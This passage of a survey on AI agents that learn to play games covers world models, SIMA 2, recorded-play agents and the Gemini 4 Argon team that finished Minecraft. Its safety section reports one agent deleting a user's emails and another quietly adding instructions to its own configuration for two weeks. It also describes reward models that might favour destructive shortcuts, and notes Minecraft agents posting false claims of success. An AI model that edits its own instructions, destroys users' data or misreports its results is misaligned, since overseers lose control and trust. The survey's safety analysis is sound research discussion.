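In one of Google DeepMind's robotics experiments, the lab's frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a robot and sends each step as a text caption to Genie 4 as it generates the scene. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers in the demonstration. The captions describe what should happen next, so a convincing video of the robot making a move is weak evidence that a real robot's control software could make that move.

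The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that, in the tests with SIMA, Genie 3 had no information about the agent's goal and responded only to its actions. That is safer for training, because a world model that receives the goal may simply generate the desired outcome.

Google DeepMind says one future application of Genie 4 is creating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, but it gives no training results. It says that details and objects can still change or drift, especially in longer sessions, and that interactions between several independent agents remain hard to model. It also mentions a few minutes of continuous use, while Mynavi News, covering the release to paying subscribers on 18 November, gives about one minute for Genie 4 and up to three for Genie 3. Either would be long enough for a short task such as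 looking for a mushroom, but the ASKA test session lasted up to an hour.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The idea behind these experiments goes back to Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, who proposed an alternative to building general AI by hand. An AI-generating algorithm would itself learn how to produce general AI. Clune's precedent is Darwinian evolution, a comparatively simple process that produced human intelligence. He names three essential parts, or pillars:

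- learning what network architecture to use;
- learning the learning algorithm itself;
- generating effective environments to learn in.

The SIMA 2 loop mainly addresses the third pillar, as XLand did with its generated games. AdA also partly addresses the second, because it learned how to learn. People still chose the basic architecture of all these agents.

Clune also suggested training an agent in a "Darwin-complete" space of environments, one that includes every type of environment. A neural network could provide such a space if it could generate the next state of any world from an agent's action. Clune is a member of the SIMA 2 team, whose paper claims that Genie has achieved this goal. That claim is premature, because Genie's worlds last a few minutes and sometimes lose objects, so it can't yet reproduce a full game of ASKA, let alone every possible environment.

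The team also writes that its agent could "continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", but the ASKA and Genie 3 experiments don't test this. The agent might keep acquiring skills, or it might stop improving once the task setter can no longer produce useful new tasks or the reward model can no longer distinguish good attempts from better ones.

### Safety when nobody chooses the skills in advance

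A system that keeps inventing tasks may learn skills its developers never considered. Clune discussed safety in his original proposal, and Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman later asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether people can predictably control the creativity of such systems. This is difficult because people build them largely to get surprising results.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, turn this into a more exact argument. They adopt a definition in which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let error(t, u) be the observer's expected error in predicting what the system produces at time u, based on everything it produced up to time t. The two conditions are then:

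Novel: for any t < u, there is a later time v at which error(t, v) > error(t, u)

Learnable: for any t < u < v, error(u, v) < error(t, v)

The first condition means that if an observer stops learning about the system, some of the system's later products will always be harder to predict than the earlier ones. The second means that watching for longer makes the products easier to predict. Random noise fails the second, because it stays just as hard to predict however long the observer watches.

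Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety test can go out of date. Testers may correctly judge that the system's next products carry an acceptable risk, even though later ones carry an unacceptable risk. In ASKA, for example, testers who examine an agent after ten rounds of practice might learn little about how it will behave after a thousand.

This argument provides limited evidence about existing systems because it includes growing unpredictability in its definition of open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and the real incidents they cite involve other kinds of agent. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software started deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. This was a memory failure that didn't require the agent to learn anything new. In another, which is closer to their concern,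 an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

Sheth and colleagues also warn that developers may build the wrong values into the learning process, so that it systematically favours bad outcomes. The reward model is an obvious place for this to happen. The SIMA 2 rubric, as the team describes it, covers completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. Suppose the agent practised in a world it shared with other players, and the fastest way to gather wood was to tear down someone's hut. Unless the reward model penalised this, the attempt would score well and the next version of the agent would be more likely to repeat it. The habit could be hard to trace to its source, because each round depends on the tasks, attempts and scores of earlier rounds.

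The SIMA 2 loop is easier to supervise than the systems with no fixed objective that most worry Sheth and colleagues. People can read the task setter's instructions and change its prompt or the rubric. But they have to notice a problem first, and they wouldn't learn what happened to the hut by reading the instruction "gather wood".

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) supports building open-ended systems but accepts that they bring notable safety risks. It argues that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how a system is designed. It treats solving these problems as a minimum specification for any system worth building. Sheth and colleagues want developers to address the risks before large-scale deployment, and in places they say before further development. Both papers oppose deploying a system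 with these problems unsolved, but they differ on how much researchers can learn about the problems before they have a working system to study.

SIMA 2 provides some support for working on both together. Researchers could run its training loop in a game for many more rounds, have people rate the videos, and check whether their ratings start to diverge from the reward model's scores. Mistakes in a game would do little harm.

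Google DeepMind's response in *SIMA 2* was to consult its Responsible Development & Innovation Team and give only a small group early access, and it singles out self-improvement as a reason for care. Restricting access limits who can use the agent, but it doesn't show what the agent would learn from further practice. For Genie 4, the lab describes safety evaluations for harmful content and a watermark on the generated video and audio. Neither addresses what an agent might learn in the worlds Genie 4 generates, which will matter more if the lab succeeds in transferring skills from these worlds to robots, as it hopes to.

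## Game-TARS, Lumine and NitroGen: learning from recorded play across many games

SIMA 2 could practise on tasks from other models only because it had first learned to play from recordings of people, which DeepMind collected in ten games and research environments. Other laboratories have tried to achieve much more with recorded play. In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on more than 500 games for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Lumine* (2025) describes another ByteDance agent, which learned a single game and can play its story for hours. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained an agent on public videos of more than 1,000 games. All three agents learned by behavioural cloning, and none practised for reward in a game as SIMA 2 did.

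### One set of controls for every program

Before one network can learn from hundreds of games, its developers need a single notation for everything a player might do. Wang and colleagues use three basic actions:

- mouseMove(dx, dy) moves the mouse by a given distance across and down.
- mouseClick(button) clicks a mouse button.
- keyPress(keys) presses and releases one or more keys.

The agent can also think or do nothing. These actions work in any program that a person can operate with a keyboard and mouse, so the team could also train Game-TARS on records of ordinary computer work. Most software agents instead use larger actions, such as "run this script" or "drag from this point to that one", which depend on the program or the operating system.

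Small actions are harder to learn. With little training data, agents that picked out points on the screen did better in Minecraft than agents with the three basic actions. The basic actions worked well once the team added 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) from other games, which raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding images, text and records of other computer work raised it to 72%. The extra data also made training longer, which may explain some of the gain.

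Games that share the same keys can use them for different actions. The first SIMA relied heavily on conventions such as W for walking forward, and Game-TARS picked up similar habits. It might still press the space bar to jump even when told that the up arrow meant jump. To counter this, the team swaps keys at random in the training recordings. In one clip, every W might become an X, while the prompt explains that X means "move forward". The agent then has to read the prompt to predict the player's actions. The team also multiplies the mouse movements in each clip by a random factor, so the agent has to judge from its earlier movements how far the mouse turns the view. These changes are a sensible answer to SIMA's reliance on conventions, but the team's published comparisons test other parts of the method.

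Lumine's action notation is designed for speed. The agent writes one mouse movement and six sets of keys five times a second, and each set of keys applies for 33 milliseconds. To reach and open a treasure chest, it might hold Shift and W to dash, release Shift, and then press F. After much engineering, the first keys arrive about 114 milliseconds after the screen image, which is fast enough for the game to run at normal speed. NitroGen instead outputs the state of a gamepad with 16 buttons and two sticks, and the game pauses while the model computes its next actions.

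### Recovering actions from video

The internet has far more gameplay video than any company could pay people to record, but ordinary videos don't show which buttons the player pressed.

Magne and colleagues looked for an exception. Some players add a small picture of a gamepad to their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. The custom began among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible. The team found 71,000 hours of such videos and recovered the actions as follows:

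1. Find the gamepad. Software takes 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of controllers. If at least 20 points line up, it cuts out that part of the screen.
2. Read the gamepad. A network examines two consecutive frames and reports the position of each stick on an 11-by-11 grid and the buttons that are down. The team trained it on eight million artificial frames, made by pasting controllers in known states onto game footage.
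3. Drop the quiet stretches. The team keeps a stretch only if the player was pressing something in at least half of its time steps. This leaves about 40,000 hours.
4. Cover the gamepad. Otherwise the game-playing network could read the answer off the screen.

To check the labels, the team recorded true inputs in six games. The network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and its predicted stick positions had an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit. The 96% may overstate its accuracy, because most buttons are unpressed most of the time. The overlays also lag slightly, and because some players reassign their buttons, the same press can trigger different actions in different videos.

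NitroGen's network then learns to predict the next 16 gamepad states from a single picture. During training, the team mixes the recorded actions a with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

xₜ goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the player's actions at t = 1. The network takes xₜ and the game image as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. To play, it starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the direction it predicts.

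Most videos have no gamepad in the corner. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, used an inverse-dynamics model, which looks at the screen before and after an action and infers what the action was. If the scenery slides to the right, the player probably moved the mouse to the left. This is easier than playing, because the model doesn't need to know what a good player would do. The difference is a small one in symbols:

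Policy: P(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Inverse-dynamics model: P(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ₊τ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The o's are pictures, the a's are actions, and τ is how far the model looks ahead. With no look-ahead, the model got 39% of keyboard events right, and its mouse movements were nearly uncorrelated with the real ones. With 100 milliseconds of look-ahead, keyboard accuracy rose to 73% and the correlation for mouse movements rose to about 0.8.

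Choi and colleagues had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 games, using software that logged every key press and mouse movement. They trained the inverse-dynamics model on such recordings for about $800 of computing. The model then labelled YouTube videos, at 20 frames a second, with the likely key presses and mouse movements between frames. After consistency checks, this added 1,055 hours from 20 games. An earlier project, VPT, had labelled Minecraft videos in the same way, but its model worked only for Minecraft.

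The labels get much worse in unfamiliar games. In Battlefield 6, a shooter that the model had not trained on, its keyboard accuracy was 48%. (The paper's text gives 63%, but its table doesn't support that figure.) The mouse movements it predicted were off in size by a factor of about three, because players choose their own mouse sensitivity. A short sample of correctly labelled play reduced that error to about 7%. In Ogu and the Secret Forest, a two-dimensional game, keyboard accuracy was only 28%, although a model trained for that game alone reached only 12%.

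Choi and colleagues tested such labels on robots, so whether they are good enough to train a game player remains an open question. Adding the labelled videos raised success at simulated navigation from 75% to 83%, but lowered it from 97% to 92% on a set of tasks with a robot arm. The team thinks that handling objects depends more on precise human examples. Similarly, in games, bad labels may well harm walking less than combat.

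In ByteDance's recordings for Game-TARS, the logged actions lagged slightly behind the matching video frames. An agent trained on these pairs would learn to recognise actions that had already happened, as an inverse-dynamics model does, instead of choosing the next one. Wang and colleagues corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen.

### Copying the last key press

A player who holds W for three seconds leaves a long row of identical entries. In the Game-TARS data, more than 90% of actions repeat the one before, so a network can predict most of them by repeating itself. Wang and colleagues therefore give repeated actions less weight in training:

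L = −Σ ωₜ log P(aₜ | history), where ωₜ = (1/2)^(kₜ − 1)

kₜ is the number of steps in a row that the player has taken the same action. If the player presses W for five steps, those steps get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and a jump right after them gets the full weight of 1.

The change lowered the network's overall accuracy on recorded actions from 59% to 47%, but it raised accuracy on steps without repetition from 12% to 39% and success in Minecraft combat from 15% to 22%.

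The other two teams removed much of the idle time from their recordings. Wang and colleagues object that waiting is sometimes the right move. The Lumine team evidently agrees in part, since it kept the pauses for its last stage of training.

### Where the reasons come from

Recordings don't contain the players' reasons either. For SIMA 2, a model made up reasons afterwards. Wang and colleagues asked players to think aloud at least three times a minute and transcribed what they said. This captured reasons during play, but some players stopped moving while they talked, so the recordings paired many thoughts with no action.

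To fix this, the team starts with steps where the agent, acting without a thought, fails to match the player's action. The agent then writes a possible thought, and the team keeps it only if the agent, given that thought, chooses the player's action. Many of the final thoughts are therefore again invented by a model, but a fluent comment unrelated to the action would usually fail this test.

Thinking at every step can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on the game. In 2048, a puzzle about combining numbered tiles, it raised the average score from 445 to 986. In the shooter Doom, it lowered the score from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because the agent sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already finished. When the agent thought only at selected moments, it scored 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom.

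### Which agents take a goal

| | Game-TARS | Lumine | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded play | over 20,000 hours, more than 500 games | 1,731 hours, one game | 40,000 hours, more than 1,000 games |
| Controls | keyboard and mouse | keyboard and mouse | gamepad |
| Memory | recent pictures and older thoughts | 20 pictures and the latest thought | none beyond the current picture |
| Accepts an instruction | yes | yes, mainly for short tasks | no |

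Game-TARS is a goal-conditioned agent. Its prompt contains the task and the meaning of the keys. In its Minecraft tests, each of more than 800 tasks had its own sentence.

NitroGen trained on the most games of the three, but it cannot take instructions. Magne and colleagues adapted its network from a robot model and removed the part that reads language. The agent does what players usually do in scenes like the one it sees. The team chose test tasks whose opening image makes the right behaviour clear, such as a fight with a large enemy. A user could not tell the agent to run away from that enemy instead.

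One of Lumine's two main versions learned from 200 hours of play paired with instructions, which GPT-4.1 wrote from short clips and activity labels. An early form of this version, which saw only the current image, succeeded on more than 80% of simple tasks in each of four categories: collecting, combat, talking to characters and puzzles. It did better when the user's instruction gave the steps. It succeeded in 20% of attempts when asked to collect a floating blue object, but in every attempt when told to climb the pillar on the right and take the object from the top.

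The other version learned from 15 hours of play with written thoughts, and it pursues longer tasks. The team tested it on the first act of the story in Genshin Impact, a large role-playing game. Lumine finished the act in 56 minutes, while new players took 78 on average and experts, who had replayed the act within the past week, took 53. The team also split the act into five parts and ran Lumine three times on each. It succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts. In the other, it fell off a platform, didn't call up the game's directions, and wandered the city until time ran out.

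This agent received one instruction, "Complete the main storyline mission". Its first thought replaced that instruction, and each later thought replaced the one before. It wrote 593 thoughts during the act, about one every six seconds, and 8.8% contained mistakes. An hour is much longer than the first SIMA's ten seconds, but the game helps a lot to keep the agent on course by naming the current quest and marking the next destination. Success at the story is therefore little evidence that Lumine would pursue a user's own goal for an hour without those markers.

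### How they did in unfamiliar games

Hired players had completed all of Genshin Impact's first region for Lumine's training data, and the written thoughts used in training came from the same act as the test. The team therefore also tested Lumine in other regions. It talked to characters about as well there, since their names appear above their heads. It was worse at collecting items because it often had to walk up to an unfamiliar object before the game showed its name, and new enemies attacked in ways it didn't know. Lumine still completed an opening mission of about an hour in the second region.

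The team reports that Lumine, with no additional training, also completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. Few agents have played for so long in a game they hadn't trained on. But both are story-driven role-playing games, like the one Lumine trained on, and familiar menus and quest markers probably helped a good deal.

Game-TARS was tested on a wider range of unseen games, but the tests were much shorter. Wang and colleagues used four browser games, including a race and a game about flying a plane, and paused each game while the agent decided what to do. Two of the tests lasted 20 seconds. In the jumping and flying games, the agent beat people who had not played them before. However, the team reports the agent's best result from at least five runs, which is a poor measure of typical play. An agent that plays well in 30% of its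 runs has an 83% chance of playing well at least once in five. The human scores are also the players' best.

Results in Doom, also unseen, are easier to trust because they are averages. Game-TARS beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every Doom map, but those general models had no comparable training in gameplay. The SIMA 2 team's tests of Gemini models without such training suggest that it matters a lot. Game-TARS scored highest, between 55% and 72%, on three groups of tasks in Minecraft, a game it had trained on, although its team describes the tasks as unseen and made sure that the starting worlds were new to the agent.

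NitroGen's gain of "up to 52%" comes from a different kind of test. Magne and colleagues left one game out, trained the network on all the others, and then trained it further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and had the same recordings and computation for the missing game. With 30 hours of play from a 3D role-playing game, the pretrained network did better by these amounts:

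- combat: 52%
- navigation: 25%
- tasks peculiar to that game: 5%

These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a network's success rate on combat tasks from 10% to about 15%, or from 50% to 76%. In a game with a top-down view and an unusual style, the average gain was 10%.

The test shows that pretraining helps somewhat in learning a new game, mostly with skills that many games share. It doesn't show that NitroGen can play a game it has never seen, because the network was first trained on hours of recordings from each game. SIMA's test on left-out environments was harder in this respect, since it allowed no further training. NitroGen's abstract originally claimed that the model "transfers effectively to unseen games". For the version at the CVPR conference in June 2026, Magne and colleagues added "When fine-tuned" and changed "strong competence" to "competence".

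### What the recordings leave out

An agent trained on recorded play has trouble learning what players rarely do. Lumine learned to pick up objects within the first 100 hours of data, and to fight and use menus after about 1,000 hours. It still had difficulty with puzzle mechanisms at the end of training, because each kind appears only occasionally in hundreds of hours of play.

Common behaviour can mislead an agent too. Players walk past most characters without speaking to them. On hard tasks, a version of Lumine trained only on play with instructions, without the unlabelled recordings, was slightly better at conversations but worse overall. The games in NitroGen's data show a similar bias. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours, while strategy games, which people usually play with a keyboard and which need more planning, are scarce.

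The more basic limit is that a recording shows what a player did, but not whether another action would have worked better. Wang and colleagues call one of their later training stages reinforcement fine-tuning, but even that stage treats the player's action as the correct answer. If the agent found a better move, the stage would discard the thought that led to it.

Magne and colleagues present NitroGen as a starting point that others can extend with language and reinforcement learning. The Lumine team is more cautious about reinforcement learning in commercial games, because these games usually don't expose their internal state or a reward signal, and they need too much graphics hardware to run thousands of copies at once. SIMA 2's developers had to supply the reward signal themselves.

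## Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft: general coding agents finish a game they were not built for

Game-TARS, Lumine and NitroGen learned to press buttons by copying recordings of people playing games. A language model that already writes software may not need that training if it can control the game through code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) tested this with Google DeepMind's frontier model. Four agents started in a new Minecraft world with the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

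Researchers had wanted an agent to finish Minecraft for years. MineDojo (2022), which introduced the research version of Minecraft that SIMA 2 later played, called this a moonshot goal. In Scientific American (2025), Clune described it as an even bigger target than finding diamonds.

A player starts with nothing and has to work through three dimensions. The game begins in the Overworld, where the player gathers materials and makes tools. In the Nether, the player collects blaze rods and ender pearls to make Eyes of Ender. Twelve eyes open a portal in an underground stronghold, and the portal leads to the End, where ten crystals keep healing the dragon.

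### Playing by writing programs

Each agent controlled its character through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots, and never saw the game's picture or pressed a key. A Mineflayer program can read the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and carry out basic actions such as digging up a block or crafting an item. A standard plugin plans walking routes. Mineflayer contains no strategy, so the agents had to decide what to do and in what order.

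An agent writes a short program, for example one that walks to a certain place and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. A bot on the game server runs the program until it finishes or reaches a time limit the agent chose. The agent then gets back text describing the character's location, its health, what it found, or the error that stopped the program, and uses this to write the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds.

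SIMA 2 needed a small, fast model to keep up with its games, but the Argon agents could use a much slower one because a program reacts at the speed of the game while it runs. However, each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. During the rest, the agent was reading or thinking and its character was largely unattended, which may explain some of the deaths. The agents partly dealt with this by writing a background loop that kept a character afloat in water.

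That loop was one of 42 helper functions that the agents kept available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and warned the others. All four agents later wrote programs that included a helper function with the fix, 655 in total.

The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, plus a brief note that they were a team of four. The paragraph stated the goal, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode and let the agents decide how to divide the work. Their other instructions were the same as for any environment, and included checking the result of each action, building reusable tools, recording lessons in a shared memory and reporting honestly. The agents also had the tools they use for software work, including web search, although neither their programs nor their chat mentions a web source.

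The agents played in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger can't kill a player. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick used the game's chat to propose a division of labour, and another, auratian, answered with a different plan. They soon settled into roles, and within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether.

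### Finding the stronghold

Finding the stronghold was a problem very well suited to writing programs. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, showing its direction but not its distance. Two throws from different places give two lines, and the stronghold should be near the point where they cross.

In the eleventh hour, janesick wrote a program that threw an eye and read its position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds. The program already contained the result of an earlier throw: a starting point P = (17.5, −164.5) and a direction u = (0.324, −0.946). These are horizontal coordinates, x and z, and one unit is one metre. If the second eye starts at Q and flies in direction v, the lines cross where

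P + t·u = Q + s·v

Here t and s are the distances from the two starting points to the crossing. The program solved for t:

t = [(Q − P) × v] / (u × v), where a × b = aₓb_z − a_zbₓ

Parallel lines never cross and make u × v zero, so the program checked for zero before dividing. With janesick's two throws, t is about 1,280 metres, which puts the crossing at (432, −1,376). The portal room was at (463, −1,406), only 43 metres away.

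An agent that plays from pixels would have to judge both angles by watching a small object fly across the screen. janesick had the eye's path as a list of exact positions and could calculate the rest with school geometry.

While carrying all twelve eyes to the portal, auratian drowned eight metres from the fourth agent, bulicame. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the time they would disappear. Bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare, and 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run it reported that the portal was open.

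### Why the dragon kept healing

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, slightly longer than everything before it combined. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state and wrote down rules, such as approaching it only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents deliberately jumped into the void, a shortcut human players also use. Dying returned them to their beds in the Overworld, and the game reset the dragon once the End was empty.

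The dragon still kept returning to full health. After about 21 hours, auratian worked out that ten crystals, each on its own obsidian pillar, were healing it. It also realized that the agents could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar, climbing up and punching the crystal. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

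The role of the crystals is one of the best-known facts about this fight, and Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. So the agents had almost certainly come across it before the run began, yet they fought for more than seven hours before acting on it.

Some of the agents' trouble came from playing through programs they wrote. An agent can write an announcement into a program before running it, so the announcement may be false. Auratian had to retract one claim of success two minutes after its program sent it. Janesick burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

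### 605 deaths

Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of the deaths to ordinary monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to the void and 47 to lava. At least four of the void deaths were deliberate. On average, each agent died about once every 11 minutes.

A player who dies in survival mode drops everything they are carrying but comes back in the same world. The agents therefore kept their portals, their bridges and the supplies in their chests. They could learn from their deaths, which would have been impossible if the game had ended at the first one.

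Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, according to HowLongToBeat figures quoted by Faldor and colleagues. The four agents finished in 27 hours, but used about 109 hours of play between them.

### What the run cost

By the time the dragon died, the four players had made roughly 24,000 model calls, reading about 1.35 billion tokens and writing about 16 million. An agent read about 56,000 tokens and wrote fewer than 700 on an average call, because it has to reread its recent history each time. The model's cache supplied 91% of the input.

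Faldor and colleagues estimate from the public price list that this cost about $520 at the introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard one. Tom's Hardware reports that the introductory price applies until 30 November 2026. The cost per agent-hour follows directly:

4 agents × 27.23 hours ≈ 109 agent-hours

$520 / 109 ≈ $4.80, and $1,040 / 109 ≈ $9.50

These are a customer's prices, not what it costs Google to run the model.

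Some press reports give higher figures. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* puts the cost at $810 or $1,620, but those totals cover the whole session, including a day of activity after the win and a fifth agent, the Observer, which only watched for cheating. 24tv.ua's *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft* divides the $1,620 by the hours up to the win to get $15 per agent-hour, which overstates the standard price by more than half.

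### How much Mineflayer helped

Mineflayer gave the agents information that human players have to find by looking, or can't get at all. It lists exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. SIMA 2 succeeded at only about half the types of short task it was given in Minecraft.

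SIMA 2 uses a small model, so part of that difference could come from the model. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models that received images of the game along with some text. It divided the route to the dragon into 24 milestones. Without a lasting memory, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an average of 6.3. With a memory that stored past images, locations and reusable procedures, Astra reached 16, but no agent finished the route.

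One of these agents mistook a wolf on a hillside for a sheep and planned to go back for food. It discovered the mistake when it enlarged the stored picture. An agent using Mineflayer would have received the word "wolf".

The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because Su and colleagues stopped each run after 36,000 steps, and an agent that died lost its changes to the world as well as its belongings. But other frontier models made much less progress with pictures, which makes it hard to credit the Argon run to general intelligence alone.

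### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their agents were the first autonomous agents to complete Minecraft using only the standard Mineflayer library. Two community projects had killed the dragon a month earlier, but with more help.

In the first, a developer called AI Bengineering gave an agent based mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent needed 388 tool calls and died only once. In the second, the engineer Ronak Malde combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks quickly from a list of options. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* explains that Astra set the goals, Jev chose each action and Mineflayer carried it out. Malde had selected the world and the route in advance.

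| | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | One Claude Opus 5 agent | GPT-6 Astra with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| Help specific to Minecraft | Mineflayer and its route planner | 37 high-level tools | Mineflayer, a chosen world and route, known coordinates |
| Time to the dragon's death | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s |
| Model cost | about $520 | about $93 | under $1 |

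The fastest run is the weakest evidence of general ability, since most of the challenge in finishing Minecraft is finding things and surviving monsters, and Malde had removed much of both. The Claude run is harder to dismiss because a single agent on a higher difficulty setting finished in about a seventh of the Argon agents' time. This suggests that the Argon agents spent many of their hours building basic skills that the 37 tools would have provided. The models also differ, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

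In Su and colleagues' tests, the same Claude Opus 5 reached only 6 of the 24 milestones without a lasting memory, and about 10 with their memory system. Whether it can finish Minecraft depends heavily on the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations and carries out its actions.

Another AI may have finished Minecraft earlier. Briefly's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* covers an AI streaming character that reportedly beat the dragon in Hardcore mode, where one death ends the game. It is unclear how much its human creator helped.

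### How strong the evidence is

The win is well documented. The game's server log records it, along with every program and chat message, and none of the programs used a server command. Neither the Observer nor the human reviewers found any cheating, but this evidence is a little weaker, because the Observer ran on the same model as the players and the reviewers read only a sample of the logs.

Faldor and colleagues describe one run, so nobody knows how often the same setup would succeed. But it was their first attempt, so they did not pick the best of several.

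They also write that winning required a coherent plan "across thousands of dependent steps". Their own timeline has thirteen dependent steps, from bare hands to the dragon. The thousands are programs. Of these, 22% ended in an error, and many others presumably repeated something that had failed. Many guides explain the order of the thirteen steps, so the agents didn't have to discover it.

Still, no earlier agent in these games had kept to one goal for more than a day. Lumine played for hours, but Genshin Impact marked Lumine's next destination on the screen. Minecraft has no such markers, and the Argon agents had to track the plan in their own notes because each agent condenses its history when that history grows too long. The goal ended when the dragon died, and the players ran only 56 more programs in the following day.

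Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the run doesn't test whether such agents could play an unfamiliar game. It also depends on a library that Minecraft enthusiasts wrote over many years. In a game without such a library, somebody would first have to build one, or the agent would have to play from the screen.

### From Voyager to Pokémon

Playing Minecraft by writing programs goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4. *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* (Yee, 2023) introduces it through an interview with Jim Fan, one of its developers at NVIDIA. Voyager also wrote Mineflayer programs. Its developers gave it an automatic curriculum and a library where it saved working programs and later looked them up by similarity.

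The Argon agents had neither. They received a general instruction to build reusable tools and record lessons, and they organised the rest themselves. Faldor and colleagues note that earlier agents like Voyager mostly reported progress in the Overworld, such as making diamond tools. Over three years, better models seem to have replaced much of the game-specific machinery, although the agents still used Mineflayer.

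Developers have made the same trade-off in Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a map and fights turn-based battles. In early 2025 Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning before every button press and spent days lost in a forest. Claude failed to finish the game in several attempts.

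Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue later that year, after several hundred hours and with much more help. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, an independent developer's harness gave the model data from the game's memory, a grid over the picture, and a text map of explored areas. Gemini could also hand difficult routes and boulder puzzles to other copies of itself. The developer sometimes stepped in, for example to correct glitches.

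The most heavily assisted run came in September 2026, when Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Jev didn't read the screen and could only choose from a list of options. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 monitored the game and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, with some suggestions from viewers. Most of the 474 entries in the harness's change log paired a failure with a correction. In one such failure, Jev walked into the same closed entrance 53 times. Much of Jev's apparent learning was people and another model improving its options. In a separate project, a developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the starting town.

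Help has not increased in every case. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness" (quoted by Strands Agents). Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) covered the result on 10 June. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had still not finished Red on Anthropic's stream, according to Tom's Hardware.

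This is better evidence than the Minecraft run that a general model can finish a long game from what it sees. Pokémon is also much easier for a slow player, because the game waits for the next button press however long the model thinks, while a Minecraft character left standing in the Nether may die before the model sends its next program.

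## ARC-AGI-3: games no agent has seen before

Minecraft and Pokémon are poor tests of whether an agent can handle something new, because it is hard to tell how much of a language model's play comes from reasoning during the game and how much from guides in its training data.

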